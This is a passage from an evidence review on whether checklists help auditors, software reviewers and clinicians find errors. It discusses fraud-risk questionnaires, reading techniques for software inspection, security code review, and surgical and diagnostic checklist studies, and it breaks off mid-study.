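Pincus suggested that auditors with the red-flag questionnaire may have been less worried because they considered fewer of the relevant facts. This would resemble the narrow searches in which radiologists overlooked a tumor. Pincus also suggested that auditors without a questionnaire concentrate on bad signs, while those with one consider a more balanced mixture of good, bad and neutral signs. If a company has three of the 19 red flags on a questionnaire, the auditor ticks "no" 16 times, and each "no" looks like good news, even if the three flags together would worry an experienced investigator.

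This may also explain an apparent conflict with the fault-tree research. In another of those experiments, people who saw the full diagram gave higher estimates of how often cars fail to start than people who saw a shortened one. Every branch of a fault tree is a way for the car to fail, whereas most items on a fraud questionnaire turn out to be absent from the company under review.

### Do irrelevant facts dilute the important ones?

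Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information on a judgment, which psychologists call dilution. Checklists might also do harm in this way, even if auditors overlook nothing. In a 1992 experiment, Hackenbrack found that auditors without a checklist gave less extreme fraud assessments when the case included irrelevant facts. Wood suspected that a checklist would make this worse.

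The reasoning is that an auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent company. Facts that match the picture raise the auditor's estimate of the risk, and facts that don't match lower it. Some mismatches should lower it, such as a strong and independent board. But a company's canceling one of its paid holidays isn't evidence for or against fraud, and an auditor who is only matching features may still find it reassuring. A red-flag checklist lists the features of a fraudulent company, so it may encourage auditors to judge by matching.

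Wood tested this on 140 senior auditors from four large firms, who averaged a little over three years of experience. Each read a case about a college textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher). In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and four of the seven board members were executives from the chief executive's family. In the low-risk version, managers received fixed salaries and the board had six outside directors. About half of the auditors had to complete a questionnaire with 19 red flags. About half also received a case with six irrelevant facts mixed in, including the canceled holiday and a cut in property taxes. Wood chose these facts by asking nine audit partners and managers which ones would not affect their judgment.

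| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, with checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| High risk, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |
| Low risk, with checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Low risk, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |

Across the two versions of the company, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the checklist by an average of 0.63 points. They had almost no effect on auditors without it, whose ratings rose by an average of 0.15 points. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment, but the evidence is modest. Wood used a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction, and found a 4 percent probability of a difference this large arising by chance. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 8 percent. The auditors without a checklist also showed no dilution, contrary to Wood's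 prediction and the earlier research.

The ratings are more favorable to the checklist than Wood's conclusion. When the high-risk case contained only relevant facts, auditors with the checklist rated it almost a full point higher than those without. Adding irrelevant facts only removed this advantage, leaving the two groups nearly equal at 6.50 and 6.60. Auditors with the checklist also distinguished better between the two companies. On average, they rated the high-risk version 1.55 points above the low-risk one, compared with about 0.85 points for auditors without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the evidence for it is nearly as strong as the evidence for dilution.

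So Wood's data don't reproduce Pincus's finding that a questionnaire lowers ratings when the risk is high. They suggest instead that a checklist can help auditors recognize a risky company, but that irrelevant information can cancel this benefit. Real audits contain a lot of irrelevant information, so this is a practical problem. Wood proposes that senior auditors, who rank below managers, fill in the checklist and leave the overall judgment to a manager, because experienced managers and partners did not show dilution in an earlier experiment. Another proposal is to calculate the initial risk rating mechanically from the answers.

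### A disclosure checklist and leniency

*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013), a study from the Netherlands, comes closer to testing what happens to problems that a checklist leaves out. It used a checklist on one subject and measured auditors' judgment on another. Auditors use disclosure checklists to confirm that a company has disclosed the required details about how it arrives at the figures in its accounts. A company can disclose all of those details and still use a questionable method.

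The researchers gave 55 auditors from a large international firm two cases about a fictitious company. In one, the company accounted for a patent's loss in value in a way that reduced current profit and built up a hidden reserve for later years. In the other, it counted revenue from a construction contract in a way that increased current profit. The auditors rated how acceptable each method was on an eleven-point scale. Before rating the methods, about half had to complete disclosure checklists taken from a list auditors use in practice, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract. The company had made every applicable disclosure on the checklists.

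Auditors who had used the checklist gave the patent method an average rating of 6.22, compared with 4.21 for those without it. For the construction contract, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. These differences are large, and the checklist should not have affected the ratings, because it contained no information about whether the methods were acceptable. The results don't prove that the checklist led auditors to the wrong answer, because the researchers had made the cases ambiguous and told the auditors that there was no single correct answer.

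The effect also depended on whether the auditor worked for the company's management, which had proposed the accounting methods, or for an independent audit committee. The checklist increased leniency more among auditors working for management, who were the strictest group without it and the most lenient with it. Van Rinsum and colleagues think auditors use a completed checklist, perhaps without realizing it, to justify an opinion that suits their client.

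They also suggest that the checklist may dilute doubts about the accounting method, or that ticking boxes may make auditors less critical. One detail favors the second idea. Auditors with the checklist mistakenly marked some disclosures as missing, on average about two in the patent case and almost three in the contract case. If a clean result had reassured them, those who marked more disclosures as missing should have been stricter about the accounting, but there was no such relationship. However, only about half of the 55 auditors used the checklist, so a weak relationship could easily have been missed.

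Unlike the fraud experiments, this one found that a checklist affected auditors' judgment of an issue the list did not cover. But the researchers pointed the auditors to the questionable method and asked for their opinion, so the experiment did not measure detection rates. Auditors who had to notice the method on their own might do worse after using a checklist, or they might notice it because the checklist requires them to read the disclosures carefully.

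### The case for keeping checklists

Audit firms have reasons to use checklists even if they don't help auditors find more fraud. Checklists make the work of different auditors more consistent, especially that of junior staff, and they leave a record. Hayes (2006) notes in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use a Decision Aid* that thorough documentation may help a firm defend itself in a lawsuit, though an audit that is easier to defend isn't necessarily better. Van Rinsum and colleagues report that when the European Commission consulted businesses on auditing, respondents worried that auditors were relying more on checklists to satisfy inspectors, at the expense of professional judgment.

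Some studies that van Rinsum and colleagues review also found that lists and similar tools improve auditors' work. In 2006, Bierstaker and Thibodeau found that auditors with a questionnaire about internal controls (the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and theft) identified more weak controls than auditors without one. In a 1996 experiment by Bonner and colleagues, a checklist that helped auditors recall what they already knew improved their probability estimates. The difference in tasks may explain why these results are better than those for red flags. An auditor looking for weak controls can take the items one at a time and report each weakness, but an auditor assessing fraud has to combine all the answers into one judgment, and a questionnaire doesn't show how much each answer should count.

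A 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke supports this explanation. Auditors with a checklist were no better at assessing the probability of management fraud than auditors without one. Auditors who used an expert system, a more advanced computer-based aid, were better at telling fraud cases from honest ones. If the difficulty is in weighing the answers, Wood's proposal to calculate the rating mechanically makes sense.

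Such a tool would work only if auditors accepted its output. Hayes reviews research in which people ignored the output of similar tools, in one case because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In Hayes's experiment with 132 senior auditors, those who considered a tool useful were more likely to rely on it, and this mattered more than their confidence. A firm that wants auditors to rely on a tool may therefore first have to convince them that it works.

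Defenders of checklists can also object, with some justification, that the harmful ones were old and generic. Pincus's questionnaire dates from the 1980s, and Asare and Wright's checklist followed the general categories of a 1997 standard. Wood's questionnaire was not specific to any audit firm. To make the task realistic, Wood also included some red flags that had no bearing on the textbook publisher. A list written for a particular industry, or revised after each fraud that auditors miss, might do better. But the objection doesn't apply to the Dutch study, where checklists made auditors more lenient even though they were short, came from current practice and dealt with the accounting topics in the two cases.

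### From risk factors to brainstorming

American auditing standards have moved some way from lists toward open discussion. The 1997 standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 82, required auditors to assess the risk of fraud separately from other risks. This resembles a narrow task, since it directs auditors' attention to fraud in general. Hayes describes an experiment by Zimbelman in which auditors who had to make this separate assessment spent more time reading about the red flags. They also budgeted more audit hours, but they did so for the honest company as well as the fraudulent one, so the requirement made them more careful without helping them decide where care was needed.

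Statement No. 99 replaced it in 2002. Audit teams now had to brainstorm about how someone could conceal a fraud at the company. They also had to question managers and others about the risks, and look for unusual transactions. Brainstorming is closer to open-ended review, because the team has to come up with possible frauds instead of checking for those that somebody else has named. The new standard still had its own set of risk factors, and Wood took the 19 red flags in the questionnaire from it.

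Another approach is to change the question auditors ask of each record. Chui (2010), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, explains that an auditor usually asks whether documents support a transaction, while a fraud specialist asks whether the transaction took place. A careful fraudster can forge a complete set of invoices, which may satisfy the auditor but not the specialist. Chui encouraged some of 85 accounting students to think like auditors and others to think like fraud specialists before they assessed a company, and concluded that the specialist's mindset can improve assessments of fraud risk. Because the participants were students, it is unclear whether a brief prompt would change the habits of working auditors.

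## Do checklists help programmers find defects?

Plain checklists mostly haven't helped programmers find more defects. Lists that come with a reading procedure have done better, although some replications haven't found this advantage. In a 1990s experiment, reviewers who followed a procedure for finding one class of defect were no worse at finding other defects than reviewers who looked for everything.

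Much of this research concerns software inspection, a formal kind of review that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s. Several reviewers search a document separately and then usually meet to agree on a list of defects. The document may be code or a requirements specification, which describes what a program should do.

### Four ways to read a specification

Researchers use the term "reading technique" for a method of searching a document. To see how the main techniques differ, suppose the specification for an invoice export contains this passage: "The customer enters a start date. The system puts all invoices after that date in one file. If the file is large, the system emails it to the customer." Dates appear as day/month/year on one page of the specification and as month/day/year on another.

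In ad hoc reading, reviewers get no guidance on how to search. A reviewer who has had trouble with vague requirements before might notice that a requirement uses the word "large" without defining it.

In checklist-based reading, the reviewer also gets a list of questions. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* gives the example "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" The reviewer has to work out where the question applies and how to answer it. Here they might ask how the export passes the file to the email system, or they might tick the item and move on.

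In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a procedure for finding one class of defect. A reviewer assigned to data inconsistencies could find the two date formats by listing each data item, noting its format wherever it appears, and comparing the entries. A reviewer assigned to missing functions might trace what happens in each case and notice that the specification omits how a customer receives a small file.

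In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as someone who will use the document. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues had reviewers read as a tester, a designer or a user. The tester writes tests for each requirement while answering five questions, including whether the requirement gives enough information to write a test and whether a programmer might interpret it differently. To test the export, the tester needs to know how big a "large" file is and whether an invoice dated exactly on the start date belongs in it. The designer sketches a design and may find that nobody has decided where the system stores the file. The user writes a manual and gets stuck explaining how to receive a small file.

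Scenario-based reading combines directed review with a procedure. Perspective-based reading mostly gives the reviewer a task, with little guidance on which flaws to look for. If perspective-based reading works, that is evidence for giving reviewers a procedure, but not necessarily a list of flaws.

### What scenario readers found outside their assigned class

Porter, Votta and Victor Basili compared ad hoc, checklist and scenario reading in an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta later repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Reviewers worked in teams of three on two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. Each reviewer had two hours to search each document alone before the team met. The researchers had found 42 defects in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them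 planted.

Every reviewer received a general classification of defects, with categories such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. The ad hoc reviewers got nothing else, so their review was not completely open-ended. Checklist reviewers also got detailed questions taken from several industrial checklists. In the scenario teams, each member followed a procedure for a different class of defect: data type inconsistencies, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

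The table shows the average share of defects that teams found, calculated from the individual team results.

| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professional teams | 26% | 16% | 38% |

The checklist helped neither group. Among the professionals it did significantly worse than ad hoc reading, although there were only four inspections with each technique. The students may have outperformed the professionals because most of each specification was in a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

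Porter and Votta estimate that the three scenarios addressed only about half of the defects that the checklist covered. According to Basili and colleagues' summary of the student experiment, scenarios helped reviewers find their assigned class of defect, and these reviewers "were no less effective at detecting other defects" than those who didn't use scenarios. This is evidence against the idea that a narrow task makes reviewers miss other things.

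This result is very different from that of the radiologists who missed a breast mass while marking lung nodules. One possible reason is that a scenario makes the reviewer read closely. To compare every item of data, a reviewer has to read the whole specification and understand much of it, and may come across other defects. A radiologist can search for small spots without thinking about what else the scan shows. The scenario readers also had the general classification, so they knew other kinds of defect existed, and a form for reporting any defect they found.

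The result doesn't prove that scenarios have no drawbacks. A study with 48 students could miss a small loss, and even teams without scenarios found only about a third of the defects, so the detection rate had little room to fall. Teams that used scenarios on the first document also had to use them on the second, because the researchers worried that people who had learned a scenario couldn't go back to reading without one. As a result, they couldn't determine whether the teams that used only scenarios were simply more able.

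### Reading as a tester, designer or user

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on software developers working for NASA, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in a second run in 1995. Each developer first reviewed two documents in their usual way. Two days later, they learned one of the three perspectives and used it on two other documents. Their usual way relied on a set of concerns that the organization had accumulated, so it was not purely ad hoc.

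Earlier research had suggested that meetings contribute little. Porter and Votta, for example, found that teams forgot or dropped about as many defects at meetings as they discovered there. The developers therefore worked alone, and Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the defects that three individuals had found. In the second run, perspective-based teams found 62 percent of the defects in specifications for a cash machine and a parking garage, compared with 48 percent for teams using the usual method. On NASA's own documents, the figures were 85 and 79 percent. The gains in the pilot were smaller and could have been due to chance.

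Perspective-based reading helped individual reviewers as well as teams, so dividing up the work can't fully explain the improvement. Reducing overlap can help a team even if no individual improves. If three reviewers each find 30 percent of the defects, together they find 30 percent if they all find the same ones, but 90 percent if they all find different ones. On the cash machine and parking garage documents in the second run, however, the average individual went from finding 25 percent of the defects to finding 32 percent. That is a relative improvement of about 30 percent, nearly the same as for the teams.

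Practice might explain part of the new technique's apparent effect. Everyone used the technique second, after reviewing two documents and receiving more training. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that the measured effect would include any learning effect.

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code*, compared perspective-based reading with a checklist in three studies of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. The developers inspected code in teams of two. Teams using perspective-based reading found more distinct defects than teams using the checklist and spent less time per defect.

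The lower cost is a stronger result than it may seem. Reading from a perspective should take at least as long as using a checklist, because the reviewer has to write something, such as test cases or a diagram of which functions call which. Each defect costs less only if

defects found with perspectives ÷ defects found with the checklist > time with perspectives ÷ time with the checklist.

For example, if a team finds 10 defects in five hours with the checklist and using perspectives takes six hours, the team must find more than 12 defects for perspectives to do better on this measure. Laitenberger and colleagues also expected perspectives to shorten meetings, because reviewers who understand the code better should need less time to explain the defects they found and dismiss false alarms.

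The Bosch studies had no ad hoc group, so they can't show whether the checklist was better or worse than having no checklist. Laitenberger and colleagues argue that checklists make inspectors miss unlisted flaws, because organizations usually build checklists from defects they have found before, and inspectors may therefore ignore kinds of defect that nobody has detected yet. This is plausible, but they measured the share of all defects found, without separating listed from unlisted ones.

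### Plain checklists against ad hoc reading

*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) analyzed 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. On average, individuals found about 53 percent of the defects, and the number they found per hour varied by a factor of ten. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of the checklist.

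*An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009), a smaller study, reports no significant difference in detection, but the checklist probably made detection worse. In the study, 20 computer science students in Nigeria, half of them with a checklist, inspected 156 lines of code containing 18 seeded errors. If the checklist made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 27 percent of the time.

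Akinola and Osofisan calculated that figure in an odd way. They sorted each group of ten into imaginary teams of one, two, three and four people, averaged the scores within each team, and then compared the four ad hoc averages with the four checklist averages. The student in a one-person team therefore counted as much as all four students in the largest team combined. By coincidence, the one-person ad hoc team had the lowest score in its group, and the one-person checklist team was tied for the highest.

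The paper also lists the individual scores. On average, students without the checklist found 46 percent of the errors and students with it found 33 percent. By a standard test on these 20 scores, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.5 percent of the time. Both groups raised about three false alarms per person.

Students with the checklist also spent less time, an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. Both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour, so the checklist may have done harm mainly by making students stop sooner, perhaps because they felt finished once they had answered the questions. If so, a minimum review time might remove most of the harm. The results don't separate errors the checklist covered from those it didn't, so they can't show whether students with the checklist also searched more narrowly.

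Other student experiments have had results more favorable to checklists. Braz and colleagues cite one by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite one by Lanubile and Visaggio that found no significant difference in inspecting requirements.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the lists contain. A reviewer learns little from a question like "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Akinola and Osofisan give an even worse example: "Is the inspected artifact correct?" Researchers who compare "a checklist" with ad hoc reading may be testing general questions like these or a list of specific faults. Scenarios turn general questions into steps, which may be why reviewers who used them did better in Porter and Votta's experiment, even though the scenarios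 covered fewer defects.

The reviewer's experience also matters, because following a procedure takes effort. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two student experiments that failed to reproduce the benefit of scenarios. The researchers who ran them noted that the students knew little about the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. In another student experiment, Cheng and Jeffery found that ad hoc readers detected more defects on average than readers using scenarios based on a program's inputs, outputs and files. They thought differences in experience had biased the result. A combined analysis of five experiments on scenarios for classes of defect still favored the scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

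Checklists may also suit some defects better than others. In modern programs, the information needed to recognize a defect is often spread across several places. For example, a loop that drops the last page of invoices may look correct until the reviewer opens another file and sees that page numbers start at zero. A checklist can lead the reviewer to the loop but may not lead them to the other file.

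In *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, Dunsmore (2002) developed three code review techniques. Reviewers used a checklist in the first, summarized what each part of the code does in the second, and followed a typical use of the program from one part to the next in the third. Dunsmore recommends that teams combine at least two techniques where practical, because different techniques may catch recurring defects, defects that require deeper understanding, and defects spread across a program.

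### Asking developers to look for security problems

Most organizations have replaced formal inspections with a lighter process in which colleagues comment online on each code change. Reviewers may have no checklist or assigned role. In this setting, Braz and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask reviewers to look for security problems, and whether also giving them a checklist helps further.

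The 150 participants, mostly software engineers, received a 160-line code change that lets users register for a website. The change contained two seeded vulnerabilities. It wrote a new user's personal data to a log file if saving the user failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Group | Found the personal data in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
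|---|---|---|
| No special instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, and given 22 questions (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, and given seven relevant questions (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The request raised the detection rate for the two vulnerabilities combined from 12 percent to 54 percent, making developers about four and a half times as likely to find one. Braz and colleagues say it made them eight times more likely, but that figure compares the odds, meaning the chance of finding a vulnerability divided by the chance of missing it.

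Adding either checklist to the request made no significant difference. Both lists covered the two vulnerabilities, so a bad choice of questions can't explain this result. However, the groups were fairly small, and the study could have missed a benefit or harm of up to about 20 percentage points.

The developers' comments suggest why the lists added so little. Some had already found the vulnerabilities before they looked at the list, and a few read it only after their review or ignored it. Others lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. One developer considered the use of MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice, not knowing it was unsafe. A rule that MD5 is unsafe might have helped this developer, but a question about whether the encryption is strong enough can't help someone who thinks it is.

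The lists did help some people. One developer overlooked the data in the log at first, then read the checklist question about it and went back to check. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. But people can find a list helpful even if they would have found the same problems without it, and ten of them said they would have.

Several developers who weren't asked to look for security problems said they had concentrated on other matters, and one had been looking at the code's structure and readability. Asking for security problems may therefore have replaced one narrow search with another. It could have made developers worse at noticing confusing code or ordinary bugs, but this experiment couldn't measure that.

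### Guided checklists and mental load

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether a checklist works better when software leads the reviewer through it. They expected guidance to reduce mental load (the demands a task makes on attention and working memory) and so leave more capacity for finding defects. They recruited 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India and analyzed the results of 67. Each developer reviewed one small and two large code changes with no checklist, a plain checklist, or the guided version.

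| | No list | Plain checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| First large change (9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Second large change (10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

Hardly any of the developers found a defect, which makes it difficult to tell whether one kind of help is better than another. Most had little or no experience of code review, and more than half had already worked over eight hours that day. The guided group's advantage on the small change was about 0.4 of a defect per person, and only 15 people were in that group. The advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and hours worked.

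Even so, Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that guidance helps inexperienced reviewers with simple code but restricts their own way of working in complex code, where a plain list is better. That would fit the comparison with the plain checklist, which did better on both large changes, and the chest X-ray study in which researchers thought a checklist had clashed with radiologists' own ways of searching. But the reviewers found too few defects to treat this as more than a hypothesis. The effect on time is clearer, since the guided group took about 60 percent longer on average without finding more defects overall.

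The results on mental load were also unexpected. Developers with the plain checklist reported less load on the second large change, as the researchers had predicted, but the guided checklist made no significant difference to load. On the small change, developers who reported a higher load found more defects. The questionnaire asked about effort as well as difficulty, so a high score may partly reflect how hard someone was trying. Reducing mental load might not help reviewers who aren't putting in enough effort.

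### Do code reviewers overlook other kinds of defect?

*First Come First Served* (2022), a paper on how a file's position affects its review, describes another experiment that tested more directly whether drawing attention to one bug makes programmers miss others. Reviewers saw a comment that identified a bug in the code, but it did not lead them to look for similar defects and overlook other kinds.

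Like the result for scenario readers, this suggests that narrowing is not inevitable. But a comment about one bug influences reviewers less than an instruction to search for a particular kind of bug. These reviewers could still look for anything, whereas the radiologists who missed the breast mass had a specific task.

*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed expert reviewers as they examined real code changes, then interviewed them. The experts used opportunistic strategies, adapting their approach as they went. A fixed reading procedure might therefore hinder them, although observation alone can't show whether they would find fewer defects with one.

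Reviewing without a checklist doesn't guarantee a broad search either. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and medical imaging study by Huang and colleagues, in which developers often relied on familiar patterns or recent experience to judge unfamiliar code. A programmer who has just spent a week fixing security problems may keep looking for them in the next review without being asked.

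## What do medical checklists show about finding errors?

The best-known medical checklists are lists of steps, and hospitals that used them well seem to have prevented infections and deaths. Diagnosis is a better test of whether a list helps people find an unknown fault, because the physician has to work out what is wrong. In the most informative experiment, a list of possible diagnoses helped medical students a great deal when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, they did slightly worse than students without a list, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

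### Surgery and catheter infections

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Most of its 19 items are checks that require no searching, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in the hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

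The researchers also tracked six safety steps. Teams carried out all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent after it. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent. In earlier studies, giving antibiotics at the right time had cut surgical infections by at least a third. At the hospital with the largest improvement, the share of patients who received them on time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and the infection rate fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent.

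But these steps can't explain all of the improvement. One hospital was already carrying out all six for 94 percent of its patients and did not improve on that, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7 percent. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped there. Haynes and colleagues also mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is observing them.

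The other famous success is a program in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to prevent infections from catheters placed in large veins near the heart. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe how it promoted five practices that US health authorities already recommended:

- washing hands
- using full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes
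- cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
- avoiding the groin as the insertion site
- removing catheters that patients no longer need

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Adjusted for differences between hospitals, the estimated reduction was 66 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 50 to 77 percent).

The checklist was only one part of this program. Staff also received training and regular feedback on their infection rates, and colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Each unit kept the necessary supplies in a cart. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, and six weeks later 43 hospitals stocked it in the carts. Reminding clinicians to use chlorhexidine would have had little effect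 in units that didn't stock it.

Pronovost and colleagues did not test the program's parts separately or measure how often staff followed the five practices. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, later controlled studies suggest that the program's effect was probably real. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues reject the popular story that a simple checklist was responsible, according to the summary of their analysis in *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*.

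### Why Ontario did not see the same improvement

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, so the checklists may have reduced deaths slightly but did not halve them.

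One explanation is that surgical teams didn't really use the checklists. Hospitals reported using them in at least 98 percent of operations, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* Leape argued that when a checklist is compulsory, whoever keeps the records will make sure every box is ticked. Ontario also didn't require team training.

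Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell by 77 percent for patients whose checklist was complete and rose for those whose team had not used it. But the patients probably differed, because a team rushing to save someone's life is more likely to skip the checklist, so these figures are not strong evidence that the checklist prevents deaths.

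Urbach and Justin Dimick debated the evidence with Haynes and Atul Gawande, a surgeon who popularized checklists, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study measured results too soon and included many minor outpatient procedures, which patients rarely die from. The second objection is weak because the death rate among patients who stayed in the hospital went from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative fall of about 8 percent, similar to the fall for all patients.

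Haynes and Gawande cite stronger evidence from places that gave hospitals more support. In Scotland, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 percent during a national safety program that emphasized the checklist, with no such fall among patients who didn't have surgery. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary program with coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick reply that South Carolina as a whole showed no improvement, and that hospitals able to complete such a program differ from others in many ways.

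A randomized trial could separate these explanations, but the only one Urbach and Dimick knew of took place in just two hospitals. It found fewer complications with the checklist and no significant change in deaths. Urbach and Dimick criticize the trial for leaving out patients whose teams were supposed to use the checklist but didn't. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review, included 13 studies, none of which was a randomized trial.

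The two sides disagree less than the title of their debate suggests. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using checklists because they improve teamwork, and Haynes and Gawande accept that a checklist's effect may be impossible to separate from that of the training that comes with it. Any benefit seems to come mainly from getting teams to talk to each other and carry out known steps, rather than from improving how they search for errors.

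### Planted errors in radiotherapy plans

Checking a radiotherapy plan is much closer to reviewing code. The plan sets out how to deliver radiation to a patient's tumor. Software can now generate it, and a medical physicist checks it for errors before treatment. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, researchers planted errors in automatically generated plans and tested whether a checklist written for such plans helped people find them.

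Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68 percent) without the checklist and then 35 of 40 (88 percent) with it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the checklist second. A test on trainees avoided that problem by using separate groups. Eight trainees without a revised checklist found 53 percent of the errors, and six with it found 70 percent, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. These totals also don't separate errors that the checklist covered from those it didn't.

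### Lists of diagnoses and reminders to think again

Diagnostic checklists come in two main kinds, according to Zwaan and Staal's 2020 evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Content-specific checklists supply medical knowledge, such as possible causes of a headache. Process-focused checklists encourage physicians to think again. One of these, SLOW, is a set of questions about how sure they are, what data are missing, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

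Most studies of the reminders, including a randomized trial of SLOW, found no effect on accuracy. Content-specific checklists have done better, though often only slightly or only for some clinicians. In several studies by Sibbald and colleagues, a checklist reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The checklist included tasks such as calculating the heart rate, so it was partly a procedure for reading the ECG. But Sibbald and colleagues later found that neither a content-specific checklist nor a process-focused one significantly improved accuracy compared with no checklist.

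Shimizu and colleagues tested both kinds of checklist, general reminders and a list of diagnoses, on 188 Japanese medical students. The students read five cases and wrote down the three most likely diagnoses for each, then answered again with each checklist in turn. In the group that saw the reminders first, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 60 to 62 percent with the reminders and then to 67 percent with the list. In the group that saw the list first, it rose from 53 to 59 percent with the list, and the reminders added only one more point. So the improvement seems to come mostly from the list, not from having another try. But the list helped only on the harder cases, and students did worse on the easy ones after reading it.

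A reminder to consider alternatives may fail because it can't supply an alternative that the physician doesn't know or can't recall. Similarly, a checklist question about whether the encryption was strong enough didn't help the developer who thought MD5 was safe.

Zwaan and Staal conclude that content-specific checklists look more promising than process-focused ones, but that the evidence is limited. The four checklist studies in an earlier systematic review, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, also had mixed results. Two of them, in cardiology, found better accuracy, but a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. In *Diagnostic Errors*, lists of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery.

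A checklist can also change how much evidence a clinician wants before making a diagnosis. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* compared therapists who used checklists for mental disorders with therapists who relied on their own judgment. The checklists helped therapists avoid diagnosing disorders that weren't there, but could also make them miss more real ones. Overall accuracy improved, but that measure could mislead a clinic that cares mostly about missed disorders.

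### A list with and without the right diagnosis

In most of these studies, a checklist might fail either because it is useless or because it omits the correct diagnosis. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, separated these two causes by controlling what was on the list. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, students watched a short video, chose from 30 tests (such as a chest X-ray), and interpreted the results themselves.

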